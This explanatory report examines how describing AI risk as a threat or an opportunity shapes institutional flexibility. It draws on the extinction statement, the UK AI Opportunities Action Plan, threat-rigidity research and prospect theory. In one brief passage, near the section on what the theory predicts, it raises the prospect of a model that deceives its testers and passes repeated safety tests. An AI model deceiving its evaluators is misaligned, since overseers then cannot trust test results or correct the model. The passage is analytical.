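# How Framing AI Risk as a Threat or an Opportunity Affects the Flexibility of Lab and Government Responses

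## What it means to frame AI risk as a threat or an opportunity

Framing means describing the same facts in a way that emphasizes one aspect, such as what people may lose or gain. In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), some writers present advanced AI as a threat that governments and companies must contain. Others present it as an opportunity that a country can handle well or badly, with growth and better services as the possible gains. Since the early 1980s, organizational researchers have argued that the choice of frame affects how decision-makers respond, including how many options they consider and whether they try anything new.

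A well-known example of the threat frame is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In a preamble, the Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to publicise how many experts took them seriously. The sentence proposes no remedy and does not mention benefits. The headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further by putting the size of the risk "on Scale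 with Nuclear War", when the signatories had agreed only that reducing it should be a comparable priority.

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) is an example of the opportunity frame. Matt Clifford, a technology investor the government commissioned to devise the plan, wrote that AI could be the "single biggest lever" for the government's main goals, economic growth above all. He recommended expanding public research computing at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating special zones where data centres would get faster planning approval. The plan lists AI safety early on among Britain's existing strengths. Clifford and the ministers behind the plan also wrote about danger, but they meant the danger of missing out. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, warned in the foreword that Britain "risks falling behind" the United States and China, and Clifford judged the risks of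 underinvesting "much greater than the risks from the opposite".

### Same facts or different facts

The statement and the plan differ in subject as well as tone, because one concerns extinction and the other concerns growth. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) distinguish two kinds of framing in *The End of Framing as we Know it*. In equivalence framing, a speaker gives logically identical information in different words. If a model refuses 990 of 1,000 requests for help with a dangerous task, its developer can report that it refused 99% of them or that it complied with 1%. In emphasis framing, the speaker chooses which facts or arguments to present. One official may talk about medicines that AI helps to design and another about pathogens, so their listeners receive different information about the same technology.

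According to *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, equivalence frames are common in politics because most political issues involve some quantity that a speaker can restate. Catastrophic AI risk has few agreed quantities, so most of the public contrast between threat and opportunity is a matter of emphasis. This makes the evidence harder to interpret because, as Cacciatore and colleagues point out, when the content differs, any effect on the audience may come from the strength of the arguments rather than the presentation. A minister who acts after reading the extinction statement may have learned from it that the heads of three AI companies take the possibility seriously, which would be a reason to act however the statement was worded.

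The same three researchers argue that a frame works only on people who already hold a matching schema, a stored pattern of ideas they use to interpret new information. An official who has spent years on pandemic planning already has a schema for understanding a comparison with pandemics. An official who has worked in industrial policy will probably find Clifford's language of investment and national strengths easier to absorb. The same document can therefore be a strong frame in one ministry and a weak one in another.

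### The three dimensions of threat and opportunity

The management scholars Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson published the standard definitions in 1987. A threat is a negative situation that will probably bring loss and over which people have "relatively little control". An opportunity is a positive situation that will probably bring gain and over which people have "a fair amount of control" (quoted in George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, 2006).

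Neither document falls at one end of all three dimensions. The extinction statement is negative and concerns the largest possible loss, but its signatories spoke of "mitigating" the risk, which assumes that people can do something about it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made this point directly in its press release by citing the world's success in cooperating to reduce the risks of nuclear war. The British plan is positive and concerns gain. On control, Kyle wanted Britain to "shape the AI revolution rather than wait to see how it shapes us", and Clifford said the alternative was a future in which others make the important decisions outside Britain's borders.

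Later research supports only two of the dimensions. George and colleagues report that studies of managers found one dimension for resources and another for control, but no separate dimension for good and bad. The two correlate only moderately (0.50 to 0.56), so a manager can fear for one without fearing for the other. The main theories concern different dimensions. The threat-rigidity thesis, which holds that threat drives people back to familiar routines, concerns the loss of control. Research on loss framing, which holds that people take greater risks to escape a loss, mostly concerns resources such as money or lives. A company that fears losing its market lead and a company that fears losing control of its own model both face a threat, but the two theories suggest that the first will take more risks and the second will be more cautious.

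There is little evidence that opportunity language has the opposite effects to threat language. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, 2001) found that threats affected organizations as earlier work had predicted, but opportunities did not. No longer calling AI a threat may therefore remove a source of rigidity without making organizations more willing to explore.

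It is also unclear whether managers think in these categories. *Strategic Issues*, a systematic review of 77 papers on how organizations handle important developments, found that 38 of the 66 papers published after Dutton and Jackson's article used their scheme. But when the researcher Smith asked managers in 1995 to define organizational problems in their own words, their 1,376 definitions included the word "opportunity" seven times and never included "threat". The reviewers suspect that many experiments created the categories they measured by giving managers a ready-made issue and asking them to classify it. This objection is weaker for AI policy, where a government has put "opportunities" in the title of its plan, but it still applies to what officials and executives tell one another in private.

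### Rigid and exploratory responses

To compare how governments and companies have responded, this report uses four questions that distinguish rigid responses from exploratory ones.

| Question | A rigid response | An exploratory response |
|---|---|---|
| How many options did the decision-makers consider? | One or two, usually familiar | Several, including unfamiliar ones |
| Who decided? | A few people at the top | A wider group, including technical staff or outsiders |
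| How new was the measure? | A repeat or extension of existing practice | Something the organization had not tried |
| How easily could they revise it? | Only at high cost or through a long procedure | At a set review date, or when new evidence arrives |

The four questions are a working yardstick for the cases that follow, not an established scale. A response will often look flexible on some questions and rigid on others. In the UK government's plan, Clifford set out several routes to computing power: public machines, private data centres in the UK and agreements with other countries. He wanted programme directors to allocate the public share with "significant autonomy", which would spread decisions out, and the special zones for data centres were a fairly new instrument. He also asked for a 10-year investment commitment. Such a long commitment reassures investors because a later government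 would find it hard to reverse, so the plan leans towards rigidity on the fourth question.

A flexible response is not always a good one. If a company discovers that intruders are copying the files that contain its most capable model, one person with the authority to disconnect the servers is more useful than a broad consultation, which would still be under way when the copying finished. Keeping the same safety test for every model lets a laboratory compare results over time. A company can also drop an easily revised safety commitment as soon as a rival releases something better. The four questions measure flexibility, and whether flexibility helped is a separate judgment in each case.

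### From description to response

The claim that framing affects flexibility depends on four steps. Someone describes AI in a certain way. Decision-makers then interpret their situation, for instance as a loss of control. That interpretation changes whom they consult, how much information they gather and how long they deliberate. These changes then shape the response. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. A minister may read an alarming report and not be alarmed, or may be alarmed and still follow the normal procedure.

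Research is thinnest on the middle of the chain. The review *Strategic Issues* criticizes a "conceptual jump" from what one manager thinks to what the whole organization does, with little study of how a group reaches agreement. Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner, in *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*, examined the idea, until then based on theory, that an issue's label changes how much top executives take part in deciding it.

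*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines one text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto calls for faster technological development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms such as surveillance and biased systems. The paper argues that each camp's story about AI narrows the range of policies that seem possible: people who warn of extinction push for centralized control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present harms come to see reform as futile.

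If Oldenburg and Papyshev are right, optimism can narrow the options as much as alarm does. Andreessen treats regulation as an enemy of progress, which removes a whole class of measures from consideration. But Oldenburg and Papyshev studied what three texts recommend, not how officials responded to them, so their work leaves open whether reading such texts leads officials to consider fewer options.

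### Why alarming words and drastic action go together

The chain from framing to response is hard to test mainly because real danger produces both alarming language and drastic action. If government scientists found that a new model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, ministers would speak of a grave threat and might issue an emergency order within days. Anyone who later compared speeches with policies would see alarming language and drastic action appear together. But the discovery would explain both, and the ministers might have issued the same order even if they had described the problem in neutral terms.

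*Discerning Threats and Opportunities* (Jackson and Dutton, 1988) provides evidence that these labels follow from the nature of the issue. It identified the features that managers associate with each label, then showed in an experiment that those features lead managers to see an issue as a threat or an opportunity.

Threat is supposed to make people consult fewer sources, but the influence can also run the other way. A 2007 study by Anderson and Nichols, which *Strategic Issues* summarizes, found that people who met more diverse information about an issue saw it as less of a threat. A government that never sought outside advice might therefore both label an issue a threat and make a narrow decision because it lacked that advice. Another study in the same review, by Amason and Mooney (2008), found that companies that had already performed well were more inclined to see issues as threats and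 were less thorough in their decisions, so success came before both. This finding is relevant to the leading AI companies, which are successful almost by definition.

Speakers can also choose a frame to justify a response they already prefer. An official who wants emergency powers, for example, has a reason to describe AI as a danger to survival, a move that international relations scholars call securitization.

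Researchers can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the danger in two main ways. They can randomly assign two groups to read the same facts, labeled as a threat for one group and an opportunity for the other, and record how each group decides. This removes the confusion with real danger, but it usually means studying individuals who read a short text, without the pressures of a cabinet or a company board. Researchers can also study an organization that changed its label while the facts stayed roughly the same, as when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. These cases involve real decisions with real stakes, but the label's effect is hard to isolate because a new name tends to arrive with a new minister or a new budget. In both kinds of test, researchers should record how the decision was made as well as the result, because the severity of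 a measure does not reliably show whether it came from a careful search or from habit.

### Companies and governments

The same warning can affect a company and a government differently. A company can change its training schedule or release date without asking a legislature, but its decision binds nobody else. If it pauses and its rivals do not, it may lose customers, and its investors will want to know why. A warning about AI therefore makes its executives fear losing control of the technology and also losing money and market position. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement while running companies that compete to build AI.

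A government can bind every company in its territory through legislation, and sometimes through emergency powers. It usually acts more slowly than a company, and repealing a law takes time and political effort. It also answers to voters, whose fears can push ministers to act before they have compared the options. A 2023 press release from the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.

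The difference between governments and companies shrinks when both court the same investors. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) credits five of the new data-centre zones with £28.2 billion in investment and more than 15,000 jobs. With that much at stake, ministers have some of the same reasons as chief executives to consider how investors will react to a warning.

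## How threat narrows information and moves decisions upward

Much of the research on alarm and rigidity goes back to "Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior", a 1981 article by the organizational researcher Barry Staw and two of his doctoral students, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton. They ran no experiments of their own. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary for people who work on team safety, they reviewed older studies of stressed individuals, cohesive groups and organizations in crisis, and proposed that threat has the same two effects on all three.

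Threat restricts the information people take in and consider. They look at fewer sources, weigh fewer alternatives and rely more on what they already believe. Threat also concentrates control, so fewer people make the decisions, usually people higher up. Together, these effects push a person or organization toward the response it has practised most.

*Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?* (Kamphuis, 2010) gives an example from the Iraq war of threat both narrowing information and moving decisions upward. In its account, the commanders of one company assumed they faced a small hit-and-run attack. It was a large ambush, but they fitted the conflicting reports to their first assumption and ordered a reaction force to drive straight into it. They also refused help from their battalion because they wanted to stay in control and keep others from interfering.

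### What counts as a threat

Amabile and Conti (1999) summarize the 1981 theory's definition of a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people perceive "impending negative or harmful consequences for their vital interests". Unlike Dutton and Jackson's 1987 definition, this one does not mention how much control people have. A warning that also offers hope of a remedy, such as the 2023 statement on extinction risk, can therefore count as a threat.

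People have to perceive the danger, so a false alarm can have the same effect as a true one, and a real danger that nobody notices has no effect. The harm must also seem impending. A minister who expects AI to become dangerous next year faces a threat in this sense, but one who expects it in several decades probably does not.

### The same two effects at three levels

In individuals, anxiety narrows attention. A student's outline of the article, *threat rigidity hypothesis* (2008), describes how a threatened person concentrates on the most prominent cues, ignores peripheral ones, interprets what remains through existing beliefs, and often fails to heed warnings or follow directions. For example, an engineer who has dealt with a faulty sensor before may take each new alarm as more proof that the sensor is faulty. Psych Safety cautions that the evidence on individuals comes largely from the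 1940s and 1950s.

Members of a threatened group spend more time with one another and less with outsiders. They seek consensus, support the existing leader and put pressure on anyone who disagrees, so they ignore unusual solutions and the most dominant members gain influence. This resembles groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor decision-making in close-knit groups. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton pointed out that every case Janis used involved an external threat, so the threat may have started the groupthink, and closeness may have mattered less than he thought.

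Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, later manipulated both cohesion and threat. They used group labels to make some groups more cohesive, and they threatened members' self-esteem. This produced the poor decisions that Janis described, which earlier experiments had mostly failed to do. The experiment supports the link between threat and bad group decisions, but it doesn't show how a cabinet would behave in an emergency, because a blow to self-esteem is much milder than a threat to survival.

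In organizations, the usual threats are scarce resources, strong competitors or a shrinking market. Under threat, managers receive more messages than they can process, so they rely on prior knowledge and simplify their communication. They centralize authority and make procedures more formal. They also cut costs and try to do existing work more efficiently.

The management scholar Rita McGrath, in *How a Threatening Situation can turn Leaders into A**holes*, quotes three examples from the 1981 article. The Penn Central Railroad kept paying dividends until its cash ran out. The *Saturday Evening Post* kept raising its price as its circulation fell. Chrysler, facing an oil crisis and rising petrol prices, continued long production runs of its largest and least fuel-efficient cars until unsold stock overflowed. Long runs are efficient when people want the cars, so Chrysler's managers were continuing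 a practice that had suited an earlier market.

These examples illustrate the effect but don't test it. They were chosen from firms that had got into trouble, and firms that kept to their habits under threat and recovered would make less memorable examples.

### Why the familiar response wins

Each of these changes removes a way for an unfamiliar option to reach decision-makers. People who consult fewer sources hear of fewer alternatives, and if they also rely on existing beliefs, they judge those alternatives by what worked before. A small group making the decision can draw only on its own members' experience, and formal procedures require everyone else to do what the organization already does.

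Each step in this process has a reasonable purpose. A leader who receives too many messages has to ignore some of them. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, note that Staw, Sandelands and Dutton considered centralization adaptive because it gives responsibility to the people closest to the organization's values and goals. Central direction also helps people coordinate when coordination is hard.

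### When rigidity helps

"Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior" (1981) calls tightening up under pressure two-edged because it can raise either an organization's chance of surviving or its chance of dying out, though later writers often cite the theory as proof that tightening up is a mistake. If a threat comes from a gradual change in familiar conditions, repeating a response that worked before may be right. If it comes from a radical change, earlier experience no longer applies and the habitual response makes the danger worse.

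Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing for Resilience*, make the same correction. They also object that researchers came to treat rigidity as nearly automatic, which would mean that organizations can adjust well only to threats that are fairly small and not especially new. They argue that some organizations have enough resources, knowledge and confidence to adapt to large threats as well.

Some researchers define rigidity as harmful. *Resilience mechanisms at work*, a paper on how employees handle stress, calls a habitual response rigidity only if it is ineffective, and "sustainability" if it works. This definition makes it impossible to test whether rigidity leads to bad results, because it excludes the successful cases.

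### When groups come apart

Groups unite behind their leaders under threat only when they blame an external cause and believe they can prevail. If they blame their own failings or do not expect to win, the 1981 article predicts that cohesion will fall, leaders will lose influence, members will dissent and control will loosen. This makes sense, since people who think their leaders caused a problem have little reason to support them, and people who expect to lose have a reason to look for other leaders.

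This condition makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. If a researcher threatens some groups and finds no centralization, a defender of the theory can reply that the groups blamed themselves or expected to fail. To rule this out, researchers have to ask members, before the outcome is known, whom they blame and what outcome they expect.

### Experiments with threatened groups

Driskell and Salas tested whether authority moves upward in small groups, using 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student sat alone and met, over closed-circuit television, a partner who was actually a recording. They told some students that he was Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others that he was Seaman Webster, whom they outranked.

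They also told some of the students that the task would take place under tear-gas drill conditions, with a small amount of gas entering the room, and that only their own final score would count for the team. They never released any gas. For each of 25 slides, the student judged which of two checkerboard patterns had more white, saw his partner's choice, and then made a final decision. The patterns gave no real basis for a correct answer, and the partner disagreed with him on most slides. The researchers measured how often a student kept his own answer after a disagreement.

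Both junior and senior students gave way more often under stress. Junior students kept their own answer in 57.0% of disagreements without stress and 41.1% with it, while the rate for senior students fell from 73.3% to 59.5%. If stress centralized authority, junior students should have given way more often and senior students less often. Instead, stress had about the same effect on both ranks, and the small difference between the two effects was well within chance (p = .79).

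Driskell and Salas suggest that people under stress want more information from others when they have no other way to check their judgment, or want to share responsibility for a possible failure. Either motive could apply to a minister deciding on a technology that few people understand, and alarm would then make the minister ask more people for advice.

In the experiment, however, every student saw his partner's choice automatically. In a real hierarchy, junior people decide whether to speak, and stress may keep them quiet even when their leader would welcome a warning. Driskell and Salas cite an earlier study of simulated landings in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take control.

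Kamphuis objected to the simplicity of experiments like this one. He gave judging which of two patterns contains more white as an example of a task in which team members do not depend on one another. In his own study, 26 three-person teams planned how to evacuate a group of people from a hostile area. One member handled intelligence, one handled logistics, and the third led the team. They received a stream of messages about roads, weather, rebels and broken vehicles, some vital and some irrelevant.

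Kamphuis told 13 of the teams that they were in a study of performance at high altitude and that the oxygen in the room would fall to levels found at up to 6,000 metres. A physician explained the possible side effects, including heart palpitations and fainting. The oxygen level never actually changed. The other 13 teams did the same task without the warning.

The threatened teams did worse on every measure he reported. He compared the measures using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 counts as large.

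| What Kamphuis measured | Change under threat | Size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of relevant but less obvious messages | Fell | 0.72 |
| Members' sense of overview | Fell | 1.03 |
| Leader's control, as rated by members | Rose | 1.17 |
| Participative leadership, as rated by members | Fell | 0.76 |
| Deliberation in e-mails | Fell | 1.05 |
| Errors in the evacuation plan | Rose | 2.06 |

These results support both halves of the theory, and the effects on control are at least as large as those on information. The estimates are rough because they come from only 26 teams. The reported significance levels match one-sided tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Under the stricter two-sided test, the results for overview, the leader's control and deliberation would still be significant at the 5% level, but those for opened messages and participative leadership would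 not.

Differences between the Navy students and the Dutch teams may explain the opposite results for leaders. The Navy students worked in pairs and had only their partner's opinion to help them. The Dutch leaders were formally responsible for coordinating two specialists and received more messages than they could easily handle. A leader in that position can save effort by cutting discussion short.

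Older experiments are similarly divided on whether leaders stop listening under stress, though in most of them subordinates deferred more. Hamblin found in 1958 that groups accepted their leader's suggestions more readily under stress. Lanzetta found in 1955 that four-person groups under stress asked for one another's opinions more and competed less for leadership. Torrance found that members of military teams deferred more to their leaders, while the leaders asked more people for their judgment.

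Gladstein and Reilly (1985) tested both halves of the theory with 24 groups in a business simulation called the Tycoon Game. Under threat, the groups took in less information, but influence did not shift toward a few members. Kamphuis credits such simulations with producing real teamwork on complex problems, but notes that they give the experimenter little control. The study is therefore closer to office life than the Navy experiment, but weaker evidence that threat alone caused the results.

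Argote, Turner and Fichman also studied whether groups centralize under threat in a 1989 experiment. Later authors disagree about what it found, so it adds little weight to either view. Kamphuis lists it as support for a constriction of control, while *Shocking the Crowd* (2017), a paper about Chinese Wikipedia, lists it among the studies that found no centralization.

In the experiments by Driskell and Salas and by Kamphuis, people responded to a harm that was described to them but never came. Ministers and executives who read forecasts about AI are in a similar position. But neither experiment tested framing. The groups without threat were told nothing about the tear gas or the thin air, whereas a test of framing would have given them a more positive account of the same danger. The difference between the groups therefore shows the effect of believing in a danger, not the effect of how it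 is described.

### Evidence from organizations

Driskell and Salas thought that group size might matter. In a two-person team, a leader under stress has to listen to the partner, who is the only source of information. The head of a large organization can turn to a few trusted subordinates and ignore the rest. If group size does matter in this way, large bodies such as ministries would centralize under stress even though small teams do not, but researchers have to study real organizations to find out.

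Ashmos and colleagues studied data from high-ranking executives at 21 defense contractors. The executives participated significantly less in resolving issues they labeled crises than in resolving those they labeled opportunities. The size of the gap depended on the company's usual climate for participation and information processing, so the same label may matter less in some companies than in others.

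If top executives take less part, the company probably has fewer views to draw on, but decisions may not have moved upward. A chief executive may have decided alone, or the executives may have left the problem to a specialist department, which would move the decision down. A simpler explanation is that urgency caused both the label and the lower participation, since real crises usually leave less time for meetings. "Crisis" is also a more urgent word than "threat", and the difference in participation might be smaller for a danger that people expect in a few years.

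*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* also supports the idea that the kind of organization matters. It compared a model in which threats lead directly to certain actions with one in which the organization's characteristics change the effect, and found that threats had both kinds of effect.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission pressed power companies to adopt new safety practices. Marcus (1988), in *Responses to Externally Induced Innovation*, found a "vicious cycle" in which poorly performing organizations followed the new requirements in a rule-bound way, and this kept their performance poor. If AI regulators require new safety tests, the companies least able to run them well could respond the same way, completing every form but learning little about their models.

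The Wikipedia paper examined a much larger and looser organization. When the Chinese government blocked the site in mainland China in 2005, some articles lost many of their editors and others lost few. On the articles that lost many, activity and conflict fell and the work became more centralized, as the theory predicts. The evidence is useful because the editors faced a real outside threat, not one arranged by researchers. But the work may have become more centralized partly because the block left fewer editors.

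### Whether information or control has better support

In *Old Habits Die Hard* (*Journal of Management*), DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of research on threat-rigidity theory. They found that the theory was popular but poorly tested, and that researchers had often departed from its assumptions and central arguments and done little to develop it. They recommend that researchers specify which kinds of threat make people rigid, study the conditions under which this happens, and use better methods to track rigidity across levels and over time.

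Some research on AI at work now uses the word "threat" very broadly. *How Ambivalence Toward Digital–AI Transformation Affects Taking-Charge Behavior* treats employees' mixed feelings about new technology as an internal threat, and reports that employees with such feelings show less initiative. Mixed feelings may well make people passive, but they are very different from an external event that endangers vital interests. Such a result supports the theory only if the theory covers almost any discomfort.

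The main tests compare as follows.

| Test | Setting | Information | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstein and Reilly | 24 groups in a business game | Narrowed | Did not centralize |
| Driskell and Salas | 78 Navy students | Both ranks used more advice | Senior students gave way more |
| Kamphuis | 26 teams planning an evacuation | Narrowed | Leaders tightened control |
| Ashmos and colleagues | Executives at 21 defense contractors | Probably narrowed | Unclear who decided instead |
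| *Shocking the Crowd* | Editors of Chinese Wikipedia | Not tested | Centralized |

The claim that threat narrows information has somewhat better support than the claim that it centralizes control. Threat narrowed information in both experiments that gave groups a complex task with many sources. The exception was a task in which the partner's opinion was the only information available. Tests of whether threat centralizes control directly contradict one another. Centralization seems to depend on whether the group has a formal leader, how many people it includes and how much work coordination takes. Most government departments and AI companies have formal leaders and many staff, so centralization is more likely there than in a pair of students, but there is little direct evidence of it.

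The evidence that threat narrows information is only modestly stronger than the evidence that it moves decisions upward. The difference rests on small samples, mostly of students and military trainees, who worked briefly on a task. Psych Safety adds that the 1981 article drew on research whose ideas of threat and control overlapped but were not identical, and that the article acknowledged its conclusions were more speculative than desired.

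### What the theory predicts for advanced AI

Officials and executives who face an unprecedented danger have no practised response to it, so they would have to borrow one. The theory implies that they would choose the response their own institution knows best. A defense ministry would tend to treat AI as a problem of secrecy and rival states. A product regulator would think of tests and licences, and an AI company would run more of its usual pre-release tests. All of these institutions would be rigid, but their policies would look quite different. Comparing AI to pandemics or nuclear weapons could also affect the choice by suggesting which existing routine to copy.

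The result would depend on how well the borrowed routine fits. Some dangers from AI, such as the theft of a model's files, are familiar enough for practised procedures to work, and Kamphuis notes that threat does not harm actions that follow set rules. A model that deceives its testers is a newer kind of problem, and repeating the same test may only give the model another chance to pass. Another review of the theory, *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* (2014), concludes that rigid responses are often harmful when a threat is large, unforeseen and new. The threat from advanced AI is new and potentially very large, but it is hardly unforeseen after years of public warnings, so institutions have time to prepare that the commanders in Iraq did not have.

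The conditions for closing ranks imply that two equally frightening warnings about AI could have opposite effects on who decides, depending on whom they blame and how much hope they offer. People who warn about AI seldom discuss this. A government that blames a rival country for the danger, and believes it can win, should unite behind its leaders and tolerate less dissent. When a company discovers a danger in its own model, the cause is internal, so the theory predicts open disagreement and weaker control from the top. A warning that humanity will probably lose control of AI whatever it does should also weaken leaders' control, because people do not expect to prevail. None of the tests in the table varied blame and hope, so this remains a deduction from the theory.

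On the four questions about flexibility, the theory predicts that leaders under threat will consider few options, decide in a small group, choose a measure that resembles an existing one, and attach formal procedures that are hard to change. The first prediction is the safest, given the evidence on information. Because the theory applies only to threats that seem impending, rigidity should appear more after a sudden event, such as an attack that used AI, than after another forecast.

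The two effects would be especially harmful together in AI. The engineers and researchers who train and test a model hold much of the knowledge about how it behaves. Kamphuis warns that when an organization that normally shares information and authority widely centralizes under threat, it can lose a lot of information and leave its leaders without the knowledge to decide. He thinks this is worse than having been centralized from the start. Many AI companies give their researchers considerable freedom, so these companies could face this problem if an emergency moved every decision to the chief executive.

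Training can reduce the effect. In a second experiment, Kamphuis studied 58 teams of officer cadets at the Netherlands Defence Academy. In training, some teams learned which member knew what and discussed how to combine that knowledge. Threat harmed coordination, awareness of one another's expertise and monitoring of one another's work in the untrained teams, but not in the trained ones.

Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, recommend copying high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents, and adopting crew resource management, the airline training that teaches crews to share information and question their captain. Sutcliffe and Vogus argue that organizations become more resilient when they give authority to the people who have the relevant knowledge. An AI company could apply this by deciding which safety researchers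 may halt a training run without the chief executive's approval. It would have to decide before a crisis, because threat-rigidity theory suggests that frightened executives would be reluctant to give up that power.

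## Why the prospect of loss can lead to gambling

Some people respond to danger by taking bigger risks. A company close to bankruptcy may stake its remaining cash on one new product, and a losing gambler may double the next bet. The threat-rigidity thesis does not explain this behavior, because it predicts that people under threat will repeat what they know. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains it by proposing that people who expect a loss will often accept a poor gamble for a chance of losing nothing. If officials and AI executives reason this way, describing AI as a likely loss could lead them to take bigger risks.

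### How prospect theory values a loss

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge a gamble by its possible gains and losses from a reference point, not by the total wealth it might leave them with, as older economic theory assumed. The reference point is usually what they have now but may be what they expected to have. Each further pound gained or lost matters less than the one before, so losing £20 feels less than twice as bad as losing £10. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size. People also give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little.

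Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the size of these effects from the choices of 25 graduate students at Stanford and Berkeley. A computer showed each student a gamble beside a series of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. Three formulas describe how the typical student treated losses and gains:

- Value of gaining x: x^0.88
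- Value of losing x: −2.25 × x^0.88
- Weight given to a loss that has probability p: p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

The exponent of 0.88 makes each additional unit count for less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count slightly more than twice as much as an equal gain. The third formula turns a 5% chance of loss into a weight of about 11%, a 50% chance into 45%, and a 95% chance into 85%.

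### A worked example

Suppose a manager must choose between a sure loss of 10 and an even chance of losing 20 or nothing. The average loss is 10 either way. The sure loss has a value of −2.25 × 10^0.88, or about −17.1. Losing 20 has a value of about −31.4, so the gamble has half that value, about −15.7. Weighting the probability at about 45% instead of 50% raises the gamble's value to about −14.3. The theory predicts that the manager will gamble with or without this adjustment.

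Now suppose the choice is between a sure loss of 1 and a 5% chance of losing 20, which again have the same average. The sure loss is worth −2.25 to the manager. If the manager weighted the gamble by its true probability, it would be worth about −1.6, and the manager would take it. But the manager treats the 5% chance as if it were 11%, which makes the gamble worth about −3.5, so the manager accepts the sure loss. People do the same when they buy insurance, paying a small premium to avoid an unlikely disaster.

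The factor of 2.25 multiplies both sides of each comparison, so it doesn't affect either choice. Both choices depend on the curve of the value function and the weighting of probabilities. Holding the average loss at 10 and changing only the odds shows where the predicted choice switches.

| Gamble, with the same average loss of 10 | Value of the gamble | Predicted choice against a sure loss of 10 (−17.1) |
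|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of losing 20 | −14.3 | Gamble |
| 25% chance of losing 40 | −17.0 | Almost indifferent |
| 10% chance of losing 100 | −22.0 | Accept the sure loss |
| 5% chance of losing 200 | −26.6 | Accept the sure loss |

Prospect theory predicts that people will gamble when a loss looks likely and be cautious when a catastrophe looks unlikely. A warning about AI could have either effect, depending on how likely it makes the loss seem to its audience.

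The students' choices fitted this pattern closely. The next table gives the share of their choices that were risk seeking, which Tversky and Kahneman defined as valuing a gamble above its average payoff.

| | Low probability (10% or less) | High probability (50% or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 78% | 10% |
| Losses | 20% | 87% |

Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four tendencies. The typical student considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14, although the average loss was $4. The same group would pay only about $155 to avoid a 90% chance of losing $200, although the average loss was $180. The students' attitudes to likely losses were almost unrelated to their attitudes to unlikely ones, so an executive who insures carefully against remote accidents may still gamble when the company is failing.

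Each student in this experiment received $25 regardless of their choices, so nobody lost any money. Tversky and Kahneman report similar results from studies with real payoffs, including one in Beijing where students could earn about three times their monthly income. Those students also overvalued small chances, but they were playing to win prizes, so the study did not test how people behave when they could lose a comparable sum.

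Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it, and they trust their weighting formula only between about 5% and 95%. An official who hears that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe might demand emergency measures or forget the figure by the next meeting, and prospect theory doesn't predict which. Tversky and Kahneman also concede that the theory is "unlikely to be accurate in detail".

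### How the reference point changes the choice

In prospect theory, framing matters because it can change the reference point from which people measure gains and losses. Suppose a government can settle for 10 billion pounds of AI investment or hold out for an even chance of 20 billion or nothing. If ministers measure outcomes from what they have today, the sure 10 has a value of about 7.6 and the gamble about 5.9 (using Tversky and Kahneman's slightly different weights for gains), so they settle. If they already think of the 20 billion as theirs, settling means a sure loss of 10 and holding out means an even chance of losing 20. They then face the same choice as the manager in the worked example, so they hold out.

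Language about opportunity can therefore make people see a loss. A minister who reads the British plan's warning about falling behind may take the leading country's position as the reference point, and then even steady progress looks like a loss.

Tversky and Kahneman admit that no formal theory explains how people choose a reference point. This makes any decision easy to explain afterwards, since an analyst can say that a company that took a large risk saw itself as losing and that one that played safe saw itself as winning. To test their theory on an AI company, a researcher would have to find out what its executives regarded as normal before they made the decision.

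Psychologists also disagree about loss aversion, the idea that losses weigh more than equal gains. *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) reports growing evidence against treating it as a basic regularity of the mind. This criticism does not affect the explanation of the manager's gamble, because the loss-aversion factor cancels out when every outcome is a loss. The criticism matters more when people risk something they have for a chance to gain more.

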